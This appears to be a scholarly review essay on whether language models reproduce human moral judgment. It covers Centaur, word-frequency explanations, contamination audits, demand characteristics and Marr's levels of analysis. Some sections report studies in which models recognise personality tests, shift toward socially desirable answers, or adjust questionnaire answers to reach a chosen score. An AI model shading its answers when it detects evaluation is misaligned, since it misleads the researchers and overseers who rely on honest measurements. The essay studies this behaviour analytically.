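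GPT-4o-mini did respond to some changes in wording, however. When "broke the hand of a wounded combatant" became "took the hand", its rating rose by 1.35 points and people's by 1.14. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise to similar wording rather than similar meaning. Their examples do show that the model had not learned to rate sentences like these as people do, though some are odd enough that a model might reasonably treat them as containing typing errors.

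### Centaur on tasks it had not seen

Centaur is an ambitious attempt to make a model respond to inputs as humans do. Binz and colleagues collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices, and rewrote the experiments as text. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and the participant's earlier choices. To do this, they added and trained new parameters amounting to 0.15% of the original model's.

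They tested Centaur first on participants and then on experiments that were not in its training data. They compared it with the original Llama and with models psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The table gives the average loss on people's choices, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
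| A familiar learning task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. The specialised model did very poorly on the three-option task partly because the researchers had fitted it to a two-option task and then applied it unchanged.

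Binz and colleagues report that Centaur also captured human choices in the Moral Machine, the experiment about self-driving cars that Takemoto used, and say that its training data contained nothing of this kind. But *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, published by Helmholtz Munich, where Binz works, lists moral dilemmas among the contents of the same dataset, so it is unclear how new the dilemmas were to Centaur. Most of the data concern learning and decision-making, which makes Centaur's record weak evidence about judgments of blame or intention.

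People tend to respond more slowly when they are less certain what to choose, and Centaur's uncertainty about each choice accounted for more of the variation in response times than Llama's did. Centaur's internal states also predicted brain activity better than Llama's did, in 94 people performing one of the tasks. Neither finding shows that Centaur and people go through the same steps. The uncertainty is a property of Centaur's output, which doesn't show how the model produced it, and a statistical fit to brain scans can succeed if model and brain contain some of the same information, even if they use it differently.

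### The critics of Centaur

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Binz and colleagues did not test Centaur severely, that it lacks the basic limits of human cognition, and that predicting behavior does not explain it. *Science* (2025) reported critics' complaints that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. Its digit recall matters little for moral vignettes, which are short, but is clear evidence that Centaur does not remember things as people do.

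Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that a theory of memory should rule some things out, such as memories that become easier to retrieve as time passes. Centaur could learn that pattern as readily as the real one if the data contained it, so its success doesn't show which mechanism people have. The paper also notes that the human participants never saw the text versions of the tasks. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether reproducing human behaviour shows that a model shares human mechanisms.

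*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) challenged even the modest claim. Centaur is normally given a participant's real choices up to that point, which can make the next one easy to predict. In a gambling task where the better option changes halfway through, a model that simply repeats the last choice will predict most choices correctly, but it will never switch options if it has to play alone. Namazova and colleagues found that when Centaur played alone, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all.

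The two groups disagree about another gambling task, in which people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way, but Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce the effect of the number of turns. They measured different things, and matching an average score is easier than matching the effect the task was designed to reveal.

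Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed or changed information that a person would need in the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing, and also when they told it always to answer "J". When only the sequence of past choices remained, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues. However, it did significantly worse in every altered condition than with the original text, so it was using some of the missing information.

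The "J" test is the least convincing of these. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant did, and the text showed that participants had not always pressed J. A good predictor should disregard an instruction that the participant has evidently ignored.

Newer evidence is more favourable. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) had AI agents invent and revise theories of how people choose between two products based on several ratings. Centaur supplied all the choices during the search. The researchers then tested the two final theories on ten human experiments that the search had not used, and found mean squared errors of 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for two standard rules of thumb. The same procedure with human participants produced theories with an error of 0.018, but the agents had derived those theories from these ten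 experiments.

Strittmatter had also worked on the critique by Namazova and colleagues, and the two results are compatible. Jagadish and colleagues argue that a simulator can help to choose between theories if it correctly reproduces the regularities on which the theories differ, even if it is wrong about other things. They expect this to work less well on tasks further from Centaur's training data. Their own task resembled one that Centaur had trained on, gave no feedback, and had trials that did not depend on one another.

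### What would count against each claim

The modest claim has to specify which cases it covers. Schröder and colleagues cite a proof by van Rooij and colleagues that no feasible procedure can use observations alone to find a model that responds like people to every possible input. If the claim covers short stories about one person's action, for example, it fails when a new story changes people's judgments but not the model's, or changes the two by clearly different amounts. The beard and mosquito cases are evidence against the claim for GPT-4o-mini, and the consent stories are evidence against it for the 2023 models.

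A model can also fail because it misunderstands the scene. Keller and Eisenmann describe tests by Ullman in which a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 recognised that the person would be misled, but often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. Pi and colleagues later found that many such errors disappeared if the story explained what a transparent bag lets someone see. People's judgments of wrongness depend heavily on what the agent believes, so a model that weighs beliefs just as people do could still reach a strange moral verdict if it misjudged what the agent believed. Researchers can check for this by first asking the model what the agent knew, then asking about blame.

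Models can give the same moral verdicts as people without sharing the process behind them. In the rules experiment, disapproval of the character seemed to drive people's answers but not those of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Those two models probably reached a human-like pattern of answers through a different process, although a single rating may be a poor measure of disapproval in a model.

A more direct test would change the proposed intermediate step and observe the verdict. In Cushman and Young's account of omission bias, that step is a judgment about who caused the harm. Researchers could try to find the part of a model's internal state that represents who caused the harm and replace it with the corresponding part from a run on a different story. If the model still judged harmful actions worse than harmful omissions by the same margin, it would not be producing the bias in the way Cushman and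 Young think people do. This would count against the strong claim only to the extent that they are right about people.

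## The view that models reproduce regularities of human text

The text-statistics reading and the argument for shared processing both start from the fact that models learn by predicting human text. Supporters of the text-statistics reading think this fact is enough to explain why models' responses match people's. If writers connect harm with intention, a model that predicts their writing will also connect them, even if it makes no moral judgments. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which Haas, Bridgers and Manzin call the facsimile problem.

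### Harm and "intentionally" in ordinary English

The best evidence for this reading is that people show something like the side-effect effect even without a story. Mizumoto (2017), in *A Simple Linguistic Approach to the Knobe Effect*, showed 98 English speakers single sentences and asked whether the adverb was natural, unnatural but not wrong, or wrong. Most people accepted "John intentionally harmed the environment", but 59% found "John intentionally improved the environment" unnatural or wrong. Cramér's V for the difference between these two sentences was 0.44, compared with about 0.59 for Knobe's original story, though that figure comes from a different question. Very few people called the "improved" sentence wrong, so most of the objections were to an odd way of speaking. Mizumoto concluded that language contributes to the effect, but did not rule out that a psychological process also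 does.

Ordinary writing shows a similar imbalance. *The Side-Effect Effect and “Intentionally”* (2026), a conference abstract with preliminary results, examined the 7,511 uses of "intentionally" in the Corpus of Contemporary American English. The word mostly accompanies violence, deception, theft and other bad conduct, and fewer than 10% of its uses are in positive contexts. Writers even attach it to verbs such as "murder" and "deceive", which already imply an intention. One explanation the abstract proposes is lexical priming, in which people have seen "intentionally" beside bad deeds so often that "intentionally harm" sounds right to them and "intentionally help" sounds odd.

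Both sources are about people, but the same frequencies could shape a model. A model trained on text with these frequencies might find "yes, he intentionally harmed it" a more likely answer than "yes, he intentionally helped it" even before it used the rest of the story. According to The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium Corpus Analysis*, Sytsma and colleagues (2019) found a similar skew in words about causing. They mapped words by the contexts they occur in and found "cause" close to "responsible" and near "blame" and "fault". This could matter for omission bias, which Cushman and Young trace to judgments about who caused a harm.

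*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports no strong side-effect effect in pretrained models and a larger one after fine-tuning. This is hard to explain by word frequencies in the pretraining text alone, since those should have produced a strong effect before fine-tuning.

### Three meanings of "statistics"

People who say that a model only reproduces statistics can mean very different things. In the simplest case, the model has memorised a vignette, such as the chairman story, along with its published result, and repeats that result when given the story again.

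Another is word association, the tendency of certain words to occur near each other whatever the sentence is about. A standard measure is pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the probability that both words occur in the same sentence, and p(a) and p(b) are the probabilities that each word occurs in a sentence. Suppose "intentionally" occurs in one sentence in 10,000 overall, but in one in 500 of the sentences that contain "harmed". It is then 20 times as common in those sentences as it is overall, which gives a PMI of about 4.3. A model that relied on such associations would lean towards "yes" whenever "harm" appeared with "intentionally", "knowingly" or "on purpose", regardless of who had done what to whom.

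The last possibility is an abstract regularity in how people assign blame. Writers may tend to call an outcome intentional when it was bad and the person acted despite foreseeing it. This pattern could hold across texts that share almost no words, such as accounts of oil spills and of broken promises.

Changing "environment" in the chairman story to an invented object, the velm, may not separate these possibilities, because all three could still produce a gap between harm and help. The rest of the story is unchanged, so it may be close enough to the original for the model to recall the published result. "Harm" and "intentionally" still appear together. A reader can also infer that harming a velm is probably bad without knowing what a velm is.

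The test improves if the researcher says what the velm is. If it is a fungus that rots orchards, harming it is good, but the wording still closely resembles Knobe's. A more thorough revision is to write a new plot in which the velm becomes scarcer or more common, and ask whether the character intentionally caused this. That removes the words "harm" and "help", so only the description of the velm shows which outcome is bad.

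| Version of the story | Memorised vignette | Word association | Regularity in blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Environment" becomes "velm", with no explanation | Gap stays if a near match is enough for recall | Gap stays | Gap stays, perhaps smaller |
| The velm is a fungus that rots orchards | Harm still counts as more intentional | Harm still counts as more intentional | Gap shrinks or reverses |
| New plot, in which the velm becomes scarcer or more common | No gap | Little or no gap | Gap depends on whether the velm is good or bad |

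These predictions need a human comparison group, since people may not reverse their answers about the fungus either.

Researchers can also calculate what word associations would produce without a language model. Static word embeddings give each word a fixed list of numbers, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. Averaging the lists for all the words in a sentence discards their order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same average. *The Pain Axis* (2026) used this control when testing whether models represent harm aimed at themselves differently from a user's account of their own suffering. On the study's scale, the difference was 1.03 in the language models and between −0.44 and 0.30 in four sets of embeddings, so vocabulary alone could not explain the language models' result. The same calculation for the chairman stories would show how much of the gap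 their vocabulary alone could produce.

### Similar wording and similar meaning

Schröder and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt that models will respond to new stories as people do. A machine-learning system can be expected to do well on new data that resemble its training data. Because a language model receives only tokens, they argue that the relevant resemblance is between token sequences, and two sentences with nearly identical tokens can have opposite meanings. A psychologist who wants to simulate a new experiment therefore cannot infer from a model's human-like answers to familiar stories that it will respond to unfamiliar ones as people would.

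Proponents of this view accept that post-training does more than teach a model to complete text, but reply that it also works on token sequences. As evidence, they say that language models have often treated "good" and "bad" as very similar, though they add that larger models make such mistakes less often.

The argument is weak where it infers what a model treats as similar from the form of its input. People receive language as letters or sounds, yet they don't group sentences by spelling. Learning to predict text encourages a model to represent "he died" and "he passed away" in similar ways, because similar text tends to follow them. Experiments are needed to show how far this happens. In Schröder and colleagues' own rewording experiment, Llama 3.1 70B changed its ratings much more than GPT-4o-mini did, although both models receive tokens.

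Similar wording doesn't reliably produce similar answers either. Oh and Demberg reversed most of Llama 2's apparent preferences by changing only the options' labels, which would not be expected if models generalised by wording. Schröder and colleagues' more cautious claim, that nothing guarantees generalisation by meaning, holds up best and supports their advice to check models against people again in every new domain.

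### When a regularity amounts to shared processing

Suppose a model passes the velm tests, meaning that its answers depend on whether the character foresaw the outcome and whether the outcome was bad, whatever the plot and wording. A defender of shared processing can reply that this is the modest version of their claim. People presumably also learned much of what they know about blame from examples. Calling the model's ability "statistical" describes how the model acquired it but leaves open what the ability is.

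One response is that predicting a judgment differs from making one. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy et al., 2025) compares a model that predicts moral verdicts to a system that perfectly predicts people's answers to mathematics problems, including their mistakes, but need not be doing mathematics. This is a good objection to treating predicted verdicts as proof of moral competence, but it is less decisive for moral psychology, where the effect under study may itself be a mistake. A system can reproduce omission bias by sharing the bias or by modelling people who have it, and its verdicts may be the same in both cases.

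A more useful distinction would depend on what information affects the model's answers. If the model registers that the chairman foresaw the harm, that information should also affect its other answers, such as whether the news of the damage surprised him, and the effect should persist when the question is reworded. A model relying on a memorised verdict or a word association would probably fail at least one of these tests. A model that passed both would have something that plays part of the role of a belief about the chairman, which is the kind of evidence a functionalist looks for.

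A model could learn an abstract rule of blame that is found in published writing but not in the judgments people give when asked, as may have happened with consent. The text-statistics reading therefore remains a distinct claim even about abstract regularities. It predicts that where writing and lay judgment differ, models will match the writing, at least until post-training changes their judgments.

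### How researchers look for contamination

Contamination is most relevant to the memorised vignette. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) counts near-duplicates of test items as contamination, along with exact copies. The most direct check is to search the training data, which *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends for fully open models, since anyone can inspect their data. An exact search for a sentence from the chairman story will find reprints, but it will miss paraphrases and textbooks that give the 82% result and describe the story in their own words.

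With closed models, researchers have to rely on indirect signs that a model has seen the test questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) combined a web search for test questions, a comparison of models' accuracy before and after the questions' surface form was changed, and a probe of whether models had stored the questions' content. Changing the form lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on ethics questions, compared with 2.1 points on history. The web search also found many of the philosophy questions online. These two results support each other, but a model that is sensitive to wording can do worse on altered questions even if it has never seen the originals.

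A membership inference test tries to use a model's behavior to establish whether a particular text was in its training data. One common approach compares the model's loss on different texts. A model trained on the chairman story should have a lower loss on that story's exact wording than on a comparable story it was not trained on. Finding a comparable story is difficult, because a plain and predictable text has a low loss even if it is new.

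The test is harder still when researchers can see only a model's answers. Janicki and Kanoulas (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, compared several methods for this situation on several models, and all of them had an AUC of about 0.5. This means the methods ranked a text from the training data above one that was not in it only about half the time, which is no better than chance.

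Researchers can also ask a model directly whether it recognizes an experiment. *CogGym* (2026) gave models the materials of published experiments and asked for the title of the source paper, without internet access. Open-weight models gave the exact title 0.11% of the time and proprietary models 3.26%, and recognition did not seem to affect how well a model matched the human data. This is mildly reassuring, but a model could know that people blame the chairman in Knobe's experiment without being able to give the paper's exact title.

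### Why absence is hard to show

A test that finds no contamination may mean that the items are clean or that the test is weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out how weak such tests can be. Some score, such as the loss, has to differ between seen and unseen items. Let *e* be the difference between the two average scores, divided by the spread of scores among unseen items, and let *m* be the number of items. To catch contamination 80% of the time with a 5% rate of false alarms, the smallest fraction of contaminated items that a test can detect is roughly

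α ≈ 2.486 / (e · √m)

With *e* at 0.5 and 1,000 items, the test can detect contamination only if it affects at least about 16% of them. With 100 items, the threshold is about 50%. The chairman experiment has two items, the harm story and the help story, and the formula gives an impossible threshold of 350%. The test could easily miss contamination even if the model had trained on both stories. Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small numbers of items, so this calculation only illustrates the problem. A moral psychologist with one famous vignette can't pool weak signals from hundreds of questions, as auditors of large benchmarks can. Running the same story 1,000 times doesn't help, because Shihab and colleagues count repeated answers to one item as a single observation.

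Some exposure has no effect on the behaviour that a test measures, so no number of test items can detect it. When Shihab and colleagues included test questions in a small model's further training, exact copies left a stronger signal than paraphrases. Much of what a model could have read about the trolley or the chairman is paraphrase. Shihab and colleagues also cite a study of 25 models by Zarzecki and colleagues in which only 201 of 335 contamination audits reached the correct result.

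If a model recites the chairman story word for word, that is strong evidence that it trained on the story, but a model that doesn't recite it may still have trained on it. Testing models on items published after their training ended avoids part of the problem, although outsiders can't always verify the training cutoff a company gives.

Existing models cannot have memorised a story written today, but Bose (2026) points out in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* that they may still have learned what an experiment of this type is supposed to show. Papers on the Knobe effect state that people call bad side effects intentional. A model that had learned this could apply it to the velm and produce the human pattern in every version of the story. Models do have this kind of knowledge about other psychological tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined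 21 models on four widely used questionnaires and found that they could recall the questions, understood the scoring, and could adjust their answers to reach a chosen score.

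## The view that models respond to being tested

A person or a language model that understands how a questionnaire works can give the answers a researcher hopes for. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, used the term demand characteristics for all the cues that convey an experiment's hypothesis to its participants. He thought that most volunteers want a study to succeed, so they try to work out the hypothesis and then behave in a way that supports it. On the view that models respond to being tested, they do something similar, and their human-like answers are better evidence of what they know about psychology experiments than of how they judge right and wrong.

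### When people know the hypothesis

In one of Orne's experiments, people spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. Some had a red panic button and had gone through the precautions of a sensory deprivation study. Others had no button, and the researchers told them that they were only a control group. Neither group experienced sensory deprivation, but they differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, as if the people with the button had. Only six of the differences were statistically significant, at a lenient threshold of 10%, and the control group had only 10 people.

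Orne's participants met the researchers in person. Researchers usually test models with a written prompt, which is more like an online survey. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis in advance. In one experiment, people read that a white supremacist group wanted to hold a rally, then said how willing they would be to allow it. Some of them read a version that stressed the group's right to free speech. The effect of knowing the hypothesis is a difference between two differences:

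demand effect = (T − C, when told) − (T − C, when not told)

T is the average answer of participants who read the free-speech version, and C is the average answer of those who read the other version. If participants try to help the researcher, the result should be above zero.

Mummolo and Peterson found no reliable sign in any of the experiments that people who had read the hypothesis changed their answers to fit it, although these people were more likely to pick it from a list afterwards. The researchers then offered some participants 25 cents to answer in line with the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, the offer increased the effect in a foreign-policy experiment by 14 percentage points. It made no detectable difference among people recruited through a survey company. Many participants couldn't identify the hypothesis even after reading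 it, so some of them were probably not paying much attention.

These results make it less likely that the human side-effect effect is a response to the experimenter's expectations. Each of Knobe's participants read only one version of the chairman story, so they had little reason to suspect that the comparison was between harm and help. The results are much weaker evidence against this explanation for models. A model also gets one version at a time, but it may have learned about both versions and the usual result in training. It also processes every word of the prompt, and its developers have trained it to give people the answers they want.

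### Recognising the experiment

A model that responds to being tested could recognise a famous experiment and give the published result, give whatever answer people approve of, or report what people would say without making a judgment of its own. These responses can lead to different answers to the same story.

A model that recognises a vignette will give a human-like answer only if it also follows the published result. The switch dilemma is one of the best-known vignettes in moral psychology, yet GPT-3.5, unlike most people, usually disapproved of diverting the trolley. Either it did not recognise the dilemma, which seems unlikely, or something else influenced its answers more than the published result did.

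### Giving the approved answer

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes, with a new session for each batch. People generally prefer to score low on neuroticism and high on the other four traits. When GPT-4 received 20 questions at a time instead of one, its scores on all five traits moved in the preferred direction. Its neuroticism score, for example, fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale. The average shift was very large, at 1.20 standard deviations of human scores.

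The researchers suggest that asking more questions at once made it easier to tell that the items came from a personality test. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a test, with only one question in the prompt, had about the same effect as asking five questions at once. Paraphrasing the items made little difference, so memorised wording doesn't explain the shift. Wording the items negatively cut the shift by about half, to 0.54 standard deviations, which suggests that a tendency to agree with statements may have contributed.

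In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave nine models invented characters with known personality profiles. The models then answered a questionnaire as those characters, either honestly or so as to make the best possible impression. When the models rated one statement at a time, the instruction to impress changed the scores a great deal. It changed them much less when the models had to choose which of two equally desirable statements fitted the character better, and the answers still largely recovered the intended profiles. The experiment measures how far models can shift their answers when told to, but it doesn't show that they do so without the instruction.

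Personality items ask respondents about themselves, whereas a vignette asks about someone else. Blaming a chairman who doesn't care about the environment is clearly a socially approved answer, which may be why some models blamed him more than people did. Social approval less clearly favours saying that he did *not* help the environment intentionally, so it explains the blame better than the side-effect effect itself. A researcher could test this explanation with Okada and colleagues' paired format, by asking whether the chairman harmed the environment "intentionally" or "knowingly, without caring". Both answers condemn him, so a bias towards socially approved answers would do little to favour either.

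### Reporting what people would say

When asked whether the chairman acted intentionally, a model might in effect answer with what most people would say. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested something close to this by asking six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three questions about the same situations. In each situation, someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes range from minor, such as a shove in a hallway, to critical, such as a beating that puts the victim in hospital. The questions were "Is it right to report it in that situation?", "Do people report it in that situation?" and "Do you report it in that situation?"

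The study used 1,296 prompts, 432 for each question, and ran each prompt three times. Every model's median rate of "yes" was above 90% on the question about what is right, and it mattered little who had committed the crime. The models predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the criminal was someone close to them. When the example was a best friend breaking into a house to steal valuables, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting him is right, citing justice and the protection of property, but that people don't report it, citing loyalty.

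When asked what they themselves would do, the models gave answers closer to what they said was right than to what they predicted people would do. This is evidence against the idea that models generally answer by describing human behaviour. A tendency to say "yes" can't explain why the models' answers about themselves and about people differed, because "yes" meant reporting the crime in all three questions.

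The study leaves two possibilities open. First, a model could answer "Is it right?" by reporting what most people would *call* right. The question "Do people report it?" doesn't rule this out, because it is about how people behave, which may be quite different from what they call right, and a vignette usually asks for a judgment. Second, "I would report it" is the socially approved answer, so the model may have given it for that reason, which fits the result as well as the model giving its own verdict does.

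If models report the majority view, that would explain why GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro gave unanimous answers about the chairman, since a model that always gave the majority's answer would never vary. But post-training could also explain the unanimity, and reporting the majority view doesn't explain GPT-3.5's answers to the switch dilemma, which fit better with a reluctance to endorse killing anyone.

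### Can another model forecast the result?

These explanations are hard to separate from moral judgment because they often predict the same answers. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a test for a similar problem in psychiatry. Ben-Zion and colleagues had given GPT-4 a clinical anxiety questionnaire. Its score rose from the low-anxiety range to the high-anxiety range after it read a story about a traumatic event, such as a car accident, and fell partway back after a relaxation text. GPT-4 may have been in a state that resembles anxiety, or it may have continued the text the way published writing about trauma would suggest.

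Schulz and Scheuber's alternatives criterion requires researchers to rule out every explanation of a result other than a process that the model shares with people. For a language model, the most important rival explanation is extrapolation from its training text. They test it as follows:

1. The researchers decide what they will measure and how close a forecast must be to count as correct.
2. They show the text that is supposed to produce the effect to at least two models from other developers, where possible including one trained before the study appeared. Each model predicts the result for a person who read the text and for a model that read it, under several wordings of the request.
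3. They ask the forecasting models whether they already know the study.
4. They run the experiment repeatedly and compare the results with the forecasts.

If the forecasts get the direction and size of the effect right, the experiment can't distinguish a model that has the state from one that reproduces the literature. Orne suggested a similar check for human experiments. He described an experiment to people who had not taken part and asked them to respond as though they had. If their responses matched the real participants', demand characteristics could explain the result.

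Schulz and Scheuber tried the test on the anxiety study. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B all said they didn't know the study, yet all three correctly predicted the size of the rise and fall, though not the scores for individual texts. In new runs of the experiment, the relaxation texts lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by more than any forecast. Schulz and Scheuber treat that as something to investigate inside the model, though on its own it isn't evidence of a state.

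They also reviewed 43 studies that used psychiatric terms for machines or induced comparable states in them. None of the studies of text-trained machines had ruled out extrapolation with a forecast or an equivalent test. Two language models classified the studies and agreed on 41 of the 43.

The chairman story would almost certainly fail this test. Any recent model was probably trained on descriptions of Knobe's experiment and could predict that people will say "yes" about the harm and "no" about the help. A new story, such as the one about the beekeeper, may not pass either, because a forecaster trained on the general finding can apply it to bumblebees. The forecasts might miss the *size* of the effect, for example by predicting about 80% and 20% where GPT-4 gave 100% and 0%. But the larger effect would be poor evidence of a process shared with people, because people don't show it.

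Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that a correct forecast doesn't show that the model lacks the process. There is also a problem specific to moral judgment. A person can predict what others will say about the chairman by judging the story and assuming that others will agree. A forecasting model might do the same, and its forecast would then be correct because it judges as people do. The most informative stories would be those in which the forecasters get people's judgments wrong but the model's own verdicts still match those judgments, because knowledge of the literature couldn't easily explain that match.

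### Noticing a test and complying with it

Models can often tell that they are taking a test. Salecha and colleagues showed models five randomly chosen questions from the personality questionnaire and asked where the questions came from. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-3.5. Newer models probably recognise such questionnaires at least as easily.

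However, recognition and bias don't always occur together. The table compares how often each model recognised the survey with how far its answers shifted when it received 10 questions at a time instead of one.

| Model | Recognised the survey | Shift towards desirable answers (human standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Over 90% | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 | Over 90% | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Over 90% for Claude 3 | 0.62 |
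| Claude 3 Haiku | Over 90% for Claude 3 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45% | 0.48 |
| PaLM 2 | 55% | 0.36 |

Claude 3 Haiku shifted less than GPT-3.5, even though Claude 3 recognised the survey about twice as often. The comparison is rough because the recognition figure covers Claude 3 as a whole, but it shows why recognition alone is weak evidence of compliance. To comply, a model must also infer which answer the researcher expects or people approve of, and that inference must change its answer. A model could recognise the chairman story as Knobe's and still give the verdict it would have given otherwise.

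Recognising a test can also make a model's answers less human-like, which is the opposite of the effect that the test-response view is meant to explain. Orne suspected that when the purpose of an experiment is too obvious, participants try so hard to be honest that they may end up biased in the opposite direction. Similarly, a model that recognises a test of omission bias might avoid showing the bias because papers on the subject describe it as an error.

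Stronger evidence comes from varying what a model is told about the test. GPT-4's answers changed when researchers told it that it was taking a personality survey. But the label also adds words to the prompt, and under the text-statistics reading, different words should lead to different answers. A corresponding experiment on the side-effect effect would name or hide the paradigm while keeping the story the same, then measure whether the gap between harm and help changes.

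## What a claim of shared moral cognition means at each level of analysis

People who disagree about whether a model makes moral judgments the way humans do often mean different things. One may mean the model's answers, another the steps that lead to those answers, and another how the model learned to give them.

Suzy's boss tells her to be in the office at exactly 9 am and tells Billy to stay away that morning. Both arrive at 9, which triggers a motion detector that goes off whenever more than one person is in the room. People tend to agree that Billy caused the detector to go off, but they agree much less when the boss asked both of them to come. Causal judgments like this can affect blame, and Cushman and Young trace omission bias to them.

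### Three questions about Billy

David Marr, a neuroscientist, proposed in 1982 that understanding an information-processing system means answering three questions about it, which he called levels of analysis.

The computational level describes the problem the system solves. Here, the system takes in a story and judges how far Billy caused the alarm. The algorithmic level describes what information the system represents and the steps it takes. One person might imagine the morning without Billy and work out whether the alarm would still have gone off. Another might decide that Billy did wrong, then look for reasons to blame him. The implementation level describes what carries out these steps, such as neurons in a brain or a chip multiplying numbers.

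Marr's example was a cash register. Shoppers expect the total not to depend on the order of the items, and arithmetic has this property, so we can use arithmetic to determine what a cash register should compute. Moral judgment has no agreed counterpart to arithmetic, so researchers can compare a model's verdict on Billy with people's verdicts, but not with a universally accepted correct answer.

Keller and Eisenmann point out that we understand a language model's hardware, code and training objective well. But we don't know the procedure that its billions of trained parameters carry out. The reverse is nearly true of people, who can at least describe some of their reasoning but whose brains are poorly understood.

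Marr's questions can also apply to either the training process or the trained network, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) explains. In training, the problem is to predict the next token, and the algorithm is the rule for adjusting the parameters. For the trained network, the questions are what it represents about Billy and what it does with that information.

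### Which evidence bears on which level

To show that a model and people compute the same function, a researcher needs matching judgments over a wide range of stories, including some where a small change alters people's answers. For *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 144 stories about causes and 62 moral dilemmas from 24 cognitive science papers. They asked 25 people for a yes-or-no answer to each story and called a story ambiguous if 40% to 60% of them said yes. GPT-4 agreed with people on 43% of the causal stories and 42% of the moral ones, the best result among the models they tested.

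That is a weak match, because by Nie and colleagues' counts, a model that called every moral story ambiguous would have agreed with people on 47% of them. GPT-4 did better on the clear cases, and newer models may do better overall. But Nie and colleagues found that models and people gave different weights to factors such as whether the harm was avoidable. This matters more than the overall score, because these weights are part of the function that a model is supposed to share with people.

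*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) matches research methods to each of Marr's levels. At the computational level, one method is to predict a model's errors from its training objective. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that shouldn't matter. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if it was 29, probably because people write "30" more often.

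The same tendency could distort moral ratings. In the hindsight experiment that showed both endings, Almeida and colleagues asked GPT-4 how probable the bad outcome had been, and it answered 50% for both in all 99 usable runs. This might be a considered estimate, but 50 is also the number people most often write when they are unsure.

To support a claim of shared moral cognition at the algorithmic level, researchers need evidence that people and models make matching errors and go through matching intermediate steps. Psychologists often use response times to study these steps. For example, people are quicker to confirm that a canary can sing than that it can fly, and one explanation is that they infer that it can fly from the fact that it is a bird. Response times are less useful for a language model, which does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token it produces, so researchers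 have to rely more on errors. Ku and colleagues describe models that take both images and text and, like people, get worse at finding an object defined by a combination of features as the number of other objects grows. They think that both people and models mix up the features when handling many items at once.

Indirect questions can also reveal associations that don't appear in a model's direct answers. GPT-4 tended to link the name Julia with "home" and "wedding" and the name Ben with "office" and "salary", but when asked directly whether women are poor managers, it advised against stereotyping. A model's stated verdict on Billy may likewise differ from the associations that shape its other answers.

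At the implementation level, an exact match between a person and a model is impossible, and functionalists think it unnecessary. Researchers can still ask which parts of a network carry the information about Billy. Ku and colleagues distinguish finding that an internal pattern correlates with a judgment from showing that it causes the judgment, which requires changing the pattern, as activation patching does. They add that algorithm and implementation are harder to separate in neural networks, so some explanations of a model's behaviour will belong to both levels.

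### Same answers, different procedures

In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. The modest version of the shared-processing reading is that models and people are weakly equivalent over some range of stories, and the strong version is that they are close to strongly equivalent.

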